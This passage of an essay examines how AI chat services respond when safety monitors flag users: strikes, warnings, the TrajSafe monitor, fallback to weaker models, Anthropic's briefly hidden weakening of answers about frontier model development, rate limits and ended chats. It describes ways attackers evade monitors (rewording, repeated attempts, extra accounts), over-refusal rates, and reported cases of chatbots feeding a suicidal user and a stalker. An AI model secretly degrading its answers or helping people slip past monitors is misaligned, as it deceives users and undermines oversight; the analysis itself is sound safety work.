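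Another reason Bickert gives is that the long blocks made it harder to spot patterns of violations and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. This matters for a safety monitor because someone who can't post provides no new evidence. Similarly, OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account and missed her second one.

All three companies cite low rates of repeat offending. Meta says nearly 80% of users with few strikes do not break the rules again within 60 days. At Xbox, a third of the players who received a temporary suspension in 2022 received another. According to YouTube's 2019 post *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*, 94% of those who get a first strike never get a second.

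Many people might have stopped anyway, and these figures don't show how many. In the Facebook study, users just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 later interventions in a week, so at least 77% of them had none, even though Facebook had not deleted the comment that put them in the study. That share would be lower over 60 days, but much of Meta's 80% probably reflects people who rarely break the rules or whom the monitor rarely catches.

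The case for warning first therefore depends more on warnings doing little harm to people than on their changing people's behaviour. The randomised tests found reductions of 6% to 10%, and the larger effect at Facebook came from a warning combined with a deletion. But none of these studies shows that starting with a suspension works better, and if most people will stop anyway, a suspension penalises many of them unnecessarily.

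### Bans

Bans can improve behaviour on the platform that imposes them. Reddit closed several hateful forums in 2015, and *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) studied the members of two of them. Many left Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. A much larger round of closures in 2020 had weaker results. *The Great Ban* (Cima et al., 2024) found that 15.6% of the affected users left and that the rest became 6.6% less toxic on average, while 5% became far more toxic. The two studies measured different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the later study shows that behaviour can improve on average while a small group gets worse, and that group may matter most in a system meant to prevent violence.

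Yildirim and colleagues point out that few such studies follow people after they leave. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021) followed two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but one, r/The_Donald, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. In their review of this research, Zhou and colleagues conclude that bans often displace harmful behaviour instead of eliminating it.

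The large effect of the 2015 forum closures is a poor guide to what closing a chat account would do. When a forum closes, its members lose their audience and one another, but someone whose chat account is closed loses neither and can continue the same conversation with another company's model the same day.

### What carries over to a private chat

Moderation on public platforms works partly by affecting how other people behave. When Facebook deleted a comment in a thread with 20 or fewer comments, it later had to hide or delete about 0.95 fewer comments there, compared with an average of 1.5 in similar threads. The reduction was still 0.88 when the researchers left out the original commenter. A private chat has no other participants, so this part of the benefit would not carry over.

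A chat also has no victim or bystander who can report what the user wrote. The service has to rely mainly on its monitor, so its warnings may reach many more harmless people. Before Twitter's test, human labellers agreed that 95% of a sample of replies eligible for the prompt were toxic. At the invented service, only about 3% of the Zscaler detector's flags would be correct. If a warning deters one harmful user in ten, the service would send about 11 warnings per person deterred with Twitter's precision, but about 330 with the Zscaler detector's, some 320 of them to harmless people. A notice in a chat should therefore explain the limit without accusing the user.

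A chat service has one advantage over a social network because it controls the reply. The model can refuse to give a dangerous detail whether or not the user changes their mind about wanting it, so deterrence matters less.

Search engines offer a closer comparison than public posts, because other users don't see the query. The best evidence concerns people searching for sexual images of children. Google has long shown a notice above the results of such searches. In February 2025, in eleven regions, it replaced a notice about reporting illegal material with one about the consequences and where to get help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the change reduced further searches of this kind in the same session by 3.8 percentage points. This estimate compares the new notice with the old one, so the effect of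 showing a notice instead of none could be larger. People clicked on a link to help 0.73% of the time.

*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web (sites that people reach through anonymising software). Over 140 days, more than 3 million searches triggered a warning. After Ahmia introduced new messages, the share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73% to 15.67%. About half of that rise probably came from a simpler page layout, since a neutral message on the new page reached 12.17% on the days when Ahmia assigned messages at random. The study found no sign that the new warnings reduced the searching, as the share of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably change.

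In March 2022, Pornhub's British site added a chatbot to the warning it shows people who search for sexual images of children. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chatbot was displayed about 2.8 million times and led to 490 visits to a helpline's website, or about one for every 5,700 displays. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs the helpline, says that in 82% of sessions with a warning, a single warning was enough to stop these searches for the rest of the session. But the evaluation had no data from before the warnings began, so it can't show how many people would have stopped without one. Searches rose again when Pornhub turned the chatbot off for a month, which suggests some deterrent effect, although Pornhub had also changed the warning's wording shortly before.

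The three sites have different users and count clicks differently, but their designs may explain part of the gap. Ahmia blocks these searches and shows the warning where the results would have been, while Google places its notice above a page of results. A chat service could follow Ahmia's example by putting the offer of help in the refusal rather than in a banner that the user can ignore.

### Minutes instead of weeks

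Strike systems suit violations that happen days or weeks apart, because users have time to learn from each penalty. In the earlier example, the monitor flags 20% of a crime writer's turns. The writer would collect seven flags in about 35 turns, perhaps in one afternoon, and would already be a persistent violator by Facebook's count. A service that uses strikes should count a new one only after it has told the user about the last one, and only after a person has confirmed the violation, as Xbox does. Otherwise, its strikes have the same problems as flags that share a cause.

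Repeated warnings would lose their effect faster in a chat than on Twitter. Twitter's prompt became less effective each time a user saw it, and a chat service could easily show a notice ten times in an hour. If the first notice doesn't work, the service should change its response instead of repeating the notice.

The brief effect of warnings is less of a problem in chats, since few last longer than the week for which Yildirim and colleagues found less hateful language after a warning. But a week is too short for someone who spends months planning. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after the ban.

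Warnings also work on people who are open to them. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025), a review of such measures, notes that researchers assume some rule-breakers act in good faith and either don't know the rules or could change their behavior. That describes many of the people who ask a chatbot for something it shouldn't provide. Someone planning an attack already knows it is wrong, and a warning mainly tells them that the monitor has flagged the conversation. They may then disguise the request, as some Twitter users disguised their swear words. For the most serious harms, a chat service should therefore skip the escalating penalties, as all three strike systems do.

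### Why distress should not earn strikes

A strike records misconduct, and expressing suicidal thoughts isn't misconduct. Lawyers for Adam Raine's parents say his messages drew two or three flags a week in December 2024. If OpenAI had treated each flag as a violation under YouTube's rules, he would have used up the warning and all three strikes within about two weeks, and OpenAI could have closed his account about four months before he died. If the allegations about ChatGPT's replies are true, losing the account might have protected him. But he would have learned that confiding in someone leads to punishment, and the closure would not have alerted anyone who could help.

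The usual measures of success are also misleading when someone is in distress. A temporary drop in commenting was an acceptable side effect of fewer violations on Facebook, but fewer distress flags may only mean that the person has stopped confiding. A service should keep distress flags out of its strike count and judge its response by whether people reach help. The clicks that Ó Ciardha and colleagues counted measure this only crudely, since someone can open a help page and close it again, but they are more useful than a fall in flags.

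## Changing the model's replies, or the model that answers

A chat service controls the reply, so it can respond to a flag by changing what the model says next or by sending the request to a different model. Both keep the conversation open and usually cause a harmless user little trouble, so their thresholds are low.

### Telling the model what the monitor found

A flag affects the reply only if the service passes the monitor's finding on to the model. The service can do this by adding an instruction, hidden from the user, to the text the model receives. *TrajSafe*, the monitor introduced in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, uses this method. After each user message, it reads the conversation so far and either lets the model answer as usual or writes an instruction about how to answer that message.

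The researchers list twelve actions the monitor can take, grouped into five families. The table applies them, with invented replies, to the man who asked what time the office car park usually empties.

| Family | What the monitor can ask for | A possible reply about the car park |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | A normal answer, perhaps with an added fact or caveat | Gives the time |
| Probe | A question about what the request means, what the user's role is, or where the conversation is heading | Asks why he wants to know |
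| Shape | A more general answer, only the safe part of it, or an account of a risk that leaves out how to cause it | Says that it varies from office to office |
| Divert | A safer goal, a specialist or a more closely controlled system, or a refusal that offers related help | Offers to draft an email asking for his belongings |
| Hard refuse | A brief refusal with no alternative | Declines to discuss the building |

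Diverting may work better with this man than asking him a question. If he only wants his belongings, the email gets them for him, and if he is planning an attack, he still hasn't learned the time. A question gives the service new evidence, but a careful attacker will have an answer ready.

A monitor that can intervene at every turn also has to learn when not to. The researchers trained TrajSafe on simulated conversations in which it tried different instructions at the same point, and they scored where each one led:

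R = ½ (1 − h) + ½ s

Here h is a classifier's rating of how harmful the finished conversation was, from 0 to 1, and s rewards restraint. In a harmless conversation of five turns, s is 1 if the monitor never intervenes and 0.24 if it intervenes once. In a malicious conversation, s is 0 if the monitor never intervenes and 1 if it intervenes once or twice, and each further intervention lowers s by 0.3.

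The researchers tested the monitor on 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios, with a language model playing the user. The table compares the monitor with OpenAI's GPT-oss-safeguard, which reduced harm the most of the ready-made classifiers tested.

| Model writing the replies | Monitor | Malicious scenarios with a harmful reply | Harmless scenarios with a needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 86.4% | 8.9% |
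| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-safeguard | 29.5% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TrajSafe | 9.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 14.4% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-oss-safeguard | 6.1% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | TrajSafe | 0.8% | 15.1% |

The model received a warning in both set-ups. When GPT-oss-safeguard flagged a message, the researchers added a fixed alert to the model's instructions, whereas TrajSafe wrote specific advice. With Llama, the fixed alert appeared on 76% of turns in malicious conversations and 23% of turns in harmless ones, compared with 40% and 5% for TrajSafe. TrajSafe prevented more harm despite intervening about half as often in malicious conversations, which suggests that the content of the warnings matters more than their frequency.

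Part of TrajSafe's lead comes from training on scenarios from the same collections as the test. On malicious tasks from a different collection, it cut Llama's harmful replies from 73.1% to 15.4%, while GPT-oss-safeguard cut them to 32.7%, so its lead shrank from three to one to about two to one. That test included only malicious tasks, so it doesn't show whether the refusal rate would also stay low.

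A service can't get the same result just by asking a language model to give advice. An untrained monitor in the same role intervened on 94% of turns in Llama's harmless conversations, and more than half of the malicious scenarios still ended in a harmful reply.

Even the trained monitor intervened on about one in eight questions from MMLU, a standard exam benchmark, but the models' accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Most of the lost marks were in law and medicine, where the monitor sometimes treated an exam question about a patient as a real consultation and had the model recommend a specialist. In a separate timing test, the monitor lengthened the average turn from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds.

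One simulated conversation shows how such a monitor can intervene on some requests without treating everything the person asks as suspect. A parent wanted to hide spyware on a 16-year-old son's phone. TrajSafe intervened at the first turn, and again at the third, when the parent asked how to secretly intercept the son's texts. It let the model answer the other three questions normally, which were about ordinary parental controls, talking to the son about online safety, and monitoring apps that he would know about. A running count of flags might have kept the parent under suspicion throughout. The lenient approach also has a risk, since a stalker who is refused spyware could ask for parental controls next.

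The simulated users followed written plans within a single session. Real attackers would be more varied, and the researchers expect some to find ways around the monitor.

### Safety summaries

TrajSafe's advice lasts only as long as the conversation, so the man with the car-park question could escape it by opening a new chat.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes OpenAI's answer to this problem, the safety summary. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about earlier messages that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited, unspecified time, and ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. The notes are separate from the memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise its replies. For now they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI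 may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

A note about earlier messages can help a model understand a later one. Adam Raine's photograph of a noose allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. A model that received the photograph with a note about his months of suicidal messages would have had much better grounds for recognising the danger.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of what a person said earlier in the same chat. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Most of that improvement probably came from the training, because the model can already read the earlier messages in a single chat. In tests across several conversations, where the summaries matter more, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for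 harm to others.

These are relative gains on tests that OpenAI made difficult on purpose, and it hasn't published the underlying rates. A gain of 50% could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Because the new rate can't exceed 100%, ChatGPT gave the intended response in at most two-thirds of the long self-harm tests before the update. For harm to others, the earlier rate could have been as high as 86%, so the smaller gain there may only mean that the model started from a higher rate.

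OpenAI also rated the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more in a note than in an ordinary reply, because a mistake in a note can affect several later chats. If a note records a novelist's murder plot as the novelist's own intention, ChatGPT may answer unrelated questions more cautiously, and the novelist won't know why. The time limit on notes helps with this. Letting people see and correct their notes would also help, but OpenAI doesn't mention that option. In OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and without them.

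### One intervention or several

Once the service has told the model to be careful, it has to decide whether to repeat the instruction. Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared the two options in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. They invented nine users and ran a 12-turn conversation with each under three conditions, for a total of 27 conversations. In the first condition, periodic interventions brought the chatbot back to what was actually established. In the second, the chatbot got a safety-minded persona once, and in the third it got nothing. Language models then rated, on a scale from −1 to 4, how far the chatbot had endorsed the user's unsupported beliefs, which was the problem in Allan Brooks's conversations.

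The repeated intervention lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with doing nothing. Compared with the single intervention, it lowered the score by 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 lower to 0.18 higher. Repetition probably added little, if anything, over 12 turns.

However, the judges were not fully blind. The researchers had removed the interventions from the transcripts, but a simple classifier could still identify the condition from the chatbot's style 56% of the time, against 33% by chance. A 12-turn test is also weak evidence about a conversation that goes on for weeks. Safeguards can weaken in long chats, and repeating an instruction takes almost no effort, so a service should probably still repeat it from time to time.

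### Handing the request to a weaker model

A more careful reply depends on the model following its instructions, and a clever attacker may persuade it not to. Fallback makes the service less dependent on those instructions, because the model that answers has less knowledge and skill that an attacker could use to cause harm.

Suppose a toxicologist asks Claude Fable 5.2 to help design a molecule that neutralises a snake toxin. Anthropic's classifiers check the request along with everything else the model reads, including its memory, uploaded files and web search results. An attached paper could therefore trigger the fallback even if the question alone would not.

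How a flagged request is handled depends on which classifier flagged it. Anthropic currently sends flagged requests about biology, chemistry, and building frontier language models to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity to the older Opus 4.8. If a request is flagged for trying to extract the model's private reasoning, it fails and no other model answers it.

Claude reruns the toxicologist's request on Opus 5 in the same conversation. A notice explains the switch, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. Opus 5 stays selected for the rest of the conversation, but the toxicologist can switch back to Fable at any time.

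Anthropic doesn't explain why the weaker model stays selected, but the way the system works suggests two reasons. The first is that a language model processes the whole conversation again before each reply, and the classifiers check whatever it reads. If the toxicologist returns to Fable and asks for help with a cover letter, the earlier question about the toxin can trigger another fallback. Anthropic says editing that question often helps. The second reason is cost. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, each model has its own cache, a stored version of text it has already processed, so every switch means preparing the conversation again for the new model.

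A service that counts flags should leave out these repeats, or the toxicologist could look like a persistent offender after asking one question.

Users can turn off the automatic switch. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or sends it to a weaker model. Developers who build on Claude get no fallback unless they set one up. Without one, their software receives a refusal with a category and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises them to reset the context automatically after a refusal. This prevents the old text from triggering the classifier again, but it may erase the history that a cumulative monitor needs.

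For a harmless user, an answer from a fallback model can be far better than a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the original Fable 5 scored 55.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the testing company Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. Including the fallback model's answers raised the score to 93.2%, recovering nearly all the value lost to the classifiers.

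The loss is larger on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on such tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the difference isn't an exact measure of the switch's effect.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the original Fable 5 has a closer comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks. The same model without the extra safeguards, which Anthropic calls Mythos 5, scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, there was a safety refusal and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Although Opus 4.8 took over in only about a fifth of attempts, Fable 5 lost about 70% of the stronger model's advantage over Opus 4.8. Chance may explain part of this, since the scores are close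 together. A loss this large would also be expected if the flagged tasks were the ones where the stronger model helped most.

Switching models protects only to the extent that the substitute is less capable of causing the harm. At launch, Anthropic sent flagged requests to its latest Opus model. That rule would no longer work for biology, because the newer Opus 5.5 is capable enough to need biology classifiers. Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. A service that uses fallback therefore has to choose a substitute for each danger separately and check that choice whenever a new model comes out.

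OpenAI left more of the decision to the user with GPT-5.6, a 2026 model since surpassed by newer ones. When a request about cybersecurity or biology looked risky, OpenAI ran a slower automated check before showing the answer. Users who didn't want to wait could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that skipped the check. OpenAI promised that this control wouldn't switch models without telling the user.

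After an account sent many risky requests, OpenAI could temporarily run the check on everything it sent to the stronger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. The checks stopped once recent activity no longer met the criteria, and new risky requests extended them. This is a sensible way to escalate against misuse, because the restriction ends on its own and a mistake mostly causes delays. Those delays would still annoy a security researcher who wanted help with something unrelated to security.

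### Handing a sensitive chat to a more careful model

Switching to a weaker model doesn't help a suicidal person, and the weaker model may miss more of what they are trying to say. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a switch to a stronger model instead. When OpenAI's system detected signs of acute distress, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's tests had found that these models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

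| | Claude's fallback | OpenAI's routing, as it began in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A request that could help someone do harm | A sensitive or emotional conversation |
| Substitute | A less capable model | A model that reasons for longer |
| Duration | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back | One message at a time |
| Notice to the user | A notice and a label on the reply | ChatGPT names the model if asked |

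Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, described the duration and the notice in a post quoted by Willison (2025). Routing one message at a time seems a poor fit for distress, which doesn't end with the message that reveals it. If someone writes about wanting to die and then asks an ordinary question about medicine, the second message needs the careful model just as much. The design can work if the router takes earlier messages into account, and OpenAI said it chose a model based on the conversation's context.

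Many users resented the switch even though OpenAI meant it to improve the replies. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported complaints that paying customers couldn't turn it off or easily tell when it had happened. Some wanted to stay with GPT-4o, the model they were used to. A sudden change of tone can feel like a rejection to someone confiding in a chatbot, so a more careful model may still do harm if its tone is unfamiliar.

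It isn't clear how much of this routing remains. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and low-cost Go plans to reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI let users turn automatic switching between the quick and reasoning models on or off, as its *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains. Both changes concern the general router for difficult questions, and the distress routing may have continued separately. But the safety gains OpenAI announced in May 2026 included gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick model, which suggests that the company now relies at least partly on making the default model safer.

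If the default model handles distress well, users still get reasonably good replies when the router misses their conversation, and nobody has to put up with a change of voice.

A service that routes such chats to another model should choose that model by testing it on conversations about distress, because a more capable model doesn't always handle them better. When Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5, its most capable at the time, it found that some responses about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. Anthropic largely fixed the problem by changing the standing instructions on Claude's website.

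### The hidden limits on Fable 5

OpenAI's users were angry about a switch that was hard to notice. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a limit that users were not supposed to notice at all.

The fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology were visible when Fable 5 launched on 9 June. For requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them, Anthropic had instead chosen to weaken the answers without notice. According to the original system card passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic could change the prompt before the model received it, use steering vectors to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or fine-tune only a small set of weights.

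Anthropic wanted the limit because Fable 5 might speed up other developers building similarly risky systems without similar safeguards, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban is least effective against the people most willing to break it. Anthropic hid the limit partly to keep it narrow and partly to save time, because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust enough. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

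Anthropic had described the plan in a 319-page document, but a user who received a weakened answer could not tell that it had been weakened. The backlash began within hours, and some critics objected to having any limit at all. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was blocking others from frontier research while using its best model for that research itself, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. He proposed instead, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), that the leading lab stop using its top model for such work and let everyone else use it. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, warned that the limit would hold back medical research that depends on AI.

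Other critics focused on the concealment. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier and a disclosed downgrade, as it did for biology. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the system card, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but had made a serious mistake by hiding the restriction.

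Mowshowitz seems right to separate whether Anthropic should restrict frontier research from whether it should hide the restriction. The first question depends on hard judgements about competition and risk. The case against hiding the restriction is much simpler, because concealment makes each false alarm more harmful. A researcher given a deliberately weakened answer may spend a week looking for a fault in their own code, when a refusal would have let them switch to another tool.

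Concealment also removes the best check on the false alarm rate. Anthropic expected very few false positives, but the people affected had no way of knowing that they should complain. The harm would have spread well beyond 0.03% of traffic, because once people in the field knew about the policy, they had reason to suspect sabotage behind any disappointing answer.

Weakening a model in a controlled way was also difficult. According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic describes as apparent distress in the model. Anthropic reports that the version it launched didn't increase that distress. Still, a method that can make a model fail in unplanned ways is a worrying safety measure, particularly when the user gets no warning.

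Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June and apologised. It began sending flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8 and would give software developers a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

The extra false positives that Anthropic described as a downside of openness may have been temporary. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier model development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, although it doesn't publish the rates.

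Visible safeguards also let attackers edit a blocked message and try again, which is one reason Anthropic charges for some blocked requests. But honest users can fix a mistake in the same way.

A notice also has to appear where somebody will see it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since made its testing software record which model produced each answer, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains. Any service whose replies go to other programs needs a similar record, because there may be nobody to read a message on a screen.

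The same standard can apply to milder changes, such as the instructions that TrajSafe gives a model. The user doesn't have to see the instructions, but the model shouldn't present a reply as complete when it has withheld something. For example, the chatbot can tell the man with the car-park question that it won't discuss when the building empties but will help him get his belongings back.

Giving him a false time might protect the manager better that evening, since he would have no reason to look for the answer elsewhere. But if a chatbot gives false answers to people it suspects, someone who has just taken an overdose can't safely rely on its answers.

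## Slowing, pausing and ending conversations, and closing accounts

However careful a reply is, the user can immediately send another message. To prevent that, a service has to restrict access by slowing messages, pausing or ending the conversation, or closing the account. An attacker can't talk a model out of these restrictions as they might talk it out of an instruction. But harmless users lose more from these restrictions than from a careful reply, and the service learns nothing more from anyone it locks out.

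### Limits, charges and waiting times

Most chat services cap the number of messages a person can send, mainly to share out computing power. A safety limit would count only flagged requests, so most people would never notice it. It works best against attackers who rely on repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt to get past a model's restrictions has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An even chance requires 69 attempts, which would take two weeks if the service accepted only five flagged requests a day. An attacker with 20 accounts could make those 69 attempts in one day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

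The crime writer from the earlier example would use up five flagged requests in about 25 turns. The service can hold back only further flagged requests, so that the writer can still get help with the dialogue. The limit would not stop the man who asked when the office car park empties, because he needs only one answer.

Charging for blocked requests makes repeated attempts more expensive without locking anyone out. When Anthropic didn't charge developers for these requests, an attacker could try thousands of versions of a prompt and pay only for those that got through. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* sets out the newer rules for Opus 5 and 5.5. Anthropic now charges for requests blocked before the reply begins if the classifier that blocked them covers biology, frontier model development, or attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Requests blocked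 at that stage for cybersecurity are still free. If a classifier of any category interrupts a reply partway through, the user pays for what the model has read and written so far.

Exempting cybersecurity is sensible because false positives are more common there, so more users would pay for the company's mistakes. Charging for blocked prompts is probably a modest deterrent. If each one costs one cent, 10,000 cost $100, which might put off a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

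Other limits apply to time instead of requests. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), parents can set quiet hours during which a teenager can't use ChatGPT. In late 2025, Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce that to zero, ABC7 News reported.

A time limit doesn't depend on a monitor, so it also works on conversations that are never flagged. Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks, or more than 14 hours a day. A daily limit of two hours would have cut that to 42 hours at most and left him more time to sleep, see other people or check his mathematics elsewhere. But a user may have a crisis while chat is closed, so the notice that chat is unavailable should include a helpline number.

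### Pausing a chat

If Claude users have turned off the automatic switch to a weaker model, a flagged message pauses the chat until they edit the message or choose another model. The rest of the chat stays intact, and nothing happens to the account.

This setting suits a toxicologist who would rather reword a question than accept a weaker answer. Editing the question won't help if an attached file caused the flag. The setting also applies in Claude Code, so a long task left running overnight may stop at the first flag, even though a weaker model could have finished it.

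The pause keeps the flagged request from the stronger model as effectively as fallback does, but it also encourages the attacker to reword the request and try again. Anthropic can accept this as long as every new version goes through the same classifier, and in biology each failure has consequences for the attacker.

Services impose a pause for a set time in the hope that a person who is angry tonight will feel differently tomorrow. That is plausible for someone raging about a manager who fired him that morning, but much less so for someone who has been planning an attack for months. When the pause covers the whole account, OpenAI calls it a temporary safety suspension, and the user can appeal through a link in the notification email.

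The service also has to decide what to do when the user comes back after a pause. If the model has no record of what led to the pause, the conversation can resume where it left off. A short period of closer monitoring, or a note like OpenAI's safety summaries, would make the pause more useful.

### Ending a conversation

Chat services began ending conversations because of faults in the model. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five turns per conversation and 50 a day, after long exchanges in which the chatbot had insulted users and declared its love for a journalist. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model. At the limit, users had to start a new conversation, in which the model had no access to the earlier one. Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days and kept raising it over the following months.

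Capping conversation length is a reasonable remedy when a model behaves worse as a conversation gets longer, which sometimes happens with ChatGPT. But the cap interrupts everyone with a long project, and a new chat loses the warning signs that built up in the old one.

In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer apps. Claude may end a chat when the user asks it to, or as a last resort when a user is persistently harmful or abusive, Claude has tried several times to redirect them, and there is no hope left of a productive exchange. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

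The user can't send new messages in a closed conversation but can start another one immediately. They can also go back to an earlier message, edit it and continue from there. Anthropic kept this option so that people wouldn't lose long conversations that matter to them. Closing a conversation is therefore a very weak barrier to misuse, since an attacker can return to the turn just before the one that went wrong.

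It is weak because Anthropic designed it mainly as part of its work on model welfare, the idea that an AI system might have interests that matter morally. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks and showed a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content. It tended to end such conversations in simulations when given the option. Its strongest aversions included requests for sexual content involving children.

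Those observations are weak evidence that Claude feels anything, because a model trained on human writing could behave the same way without experiencing anything. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain about Claude's moral status. It argues that the measure's drawbacks are so small that it is worth taking even if the chance of a benefit is small. This follows from the threshold rule, which allows a response on very weak evidence when C is close to zero. C stays low only because the user can start again immediately, so the argument would no longer hold if Anthropic turned the feature into a strong safeguard.

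OpenAI's October 2026 plan to end chats automatically targets the user's behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the plan covers fixation on violence in general and on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI was developing it with experts in mental health and violence prevention.

| | Bing, February 2023 | Claude, from August 2025 | ChatGPT, announced October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Five turns | Persistent abuse or harmful requests after several attempts at redirection, or the user's own request | Signs of fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone |
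| Exception | None | Possible imminent risk to the user or to others | None reported |
| Afterwards | The user starts a new chat, up to a daily limit | The user starts a new chat or edits an earlier message | OpenAI may pause the account after several endings |

Anthropic and OpenAI currently have different policies for a user who may hurt someone else. Anthropic tells Claude to stay in the conversation if the danger may be imminent, while signs of danger lead ChatGPT to end it. The policies are compatible in principle, because a person can be fixated on violence for years without being about to act. But a monitor has to distinguish fixation from imminent danger using only text, and OpenAI says it is still working on recognising warning signs reliably.

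A good argument for OpenAI's approach is that refusing dangerous details doesn't stop a chatbot from feeding an obsession. The man in the stalking suit allegedly used ChatGPT to write a series of clinical-looking reports about his former girlfriend, none of which needed to contain anything like a weapon design. Ending the chat would at least have interrupted him. If he had opened a new one, the count of ended chats could have led to a pause.

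Three ended conversations, like three flags, may all result from a single misreading of a novelist's plot. OpenAI should have a person check why the first conversation was ended before it counts the second against the user.

The feature has probably launched or is about to. On 30 October, OpenAI promised to begin introducing its new safeguards within a few weeks. Its help page on account restrictions now refers readers to an article about why ChatGPT ended their conversation, or suspended their account, over concerns about violence. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing how many chats it ends. Without that number and a sample of the chats, outsiders can't tell whether the feature mostly interrupts dangerous people or people writing fiction.

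### Closing an account

According to its help page, OpenAI may warn users, suspend their accounts temporarily or close them permanently. It may issue a warning for harmful content, attempts to get around safeguards, or misuse such as spam and phishing, and further violations can lead to closure. The grounds for closure include child exploitation, facilitating violence, harassment and fraud. OpenAI considers the law, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations when choosing a penalty. It can also disable an account for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a missed deadline for age verification.

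Anthropic can likewise suspend or end a user's access. It also uses unspecified "account trust signals" so that its safeguards on Opus models block fewer legitimate requests. This should help people with a long, harmless record, but it gives others a reason to steal or buy old accounts.

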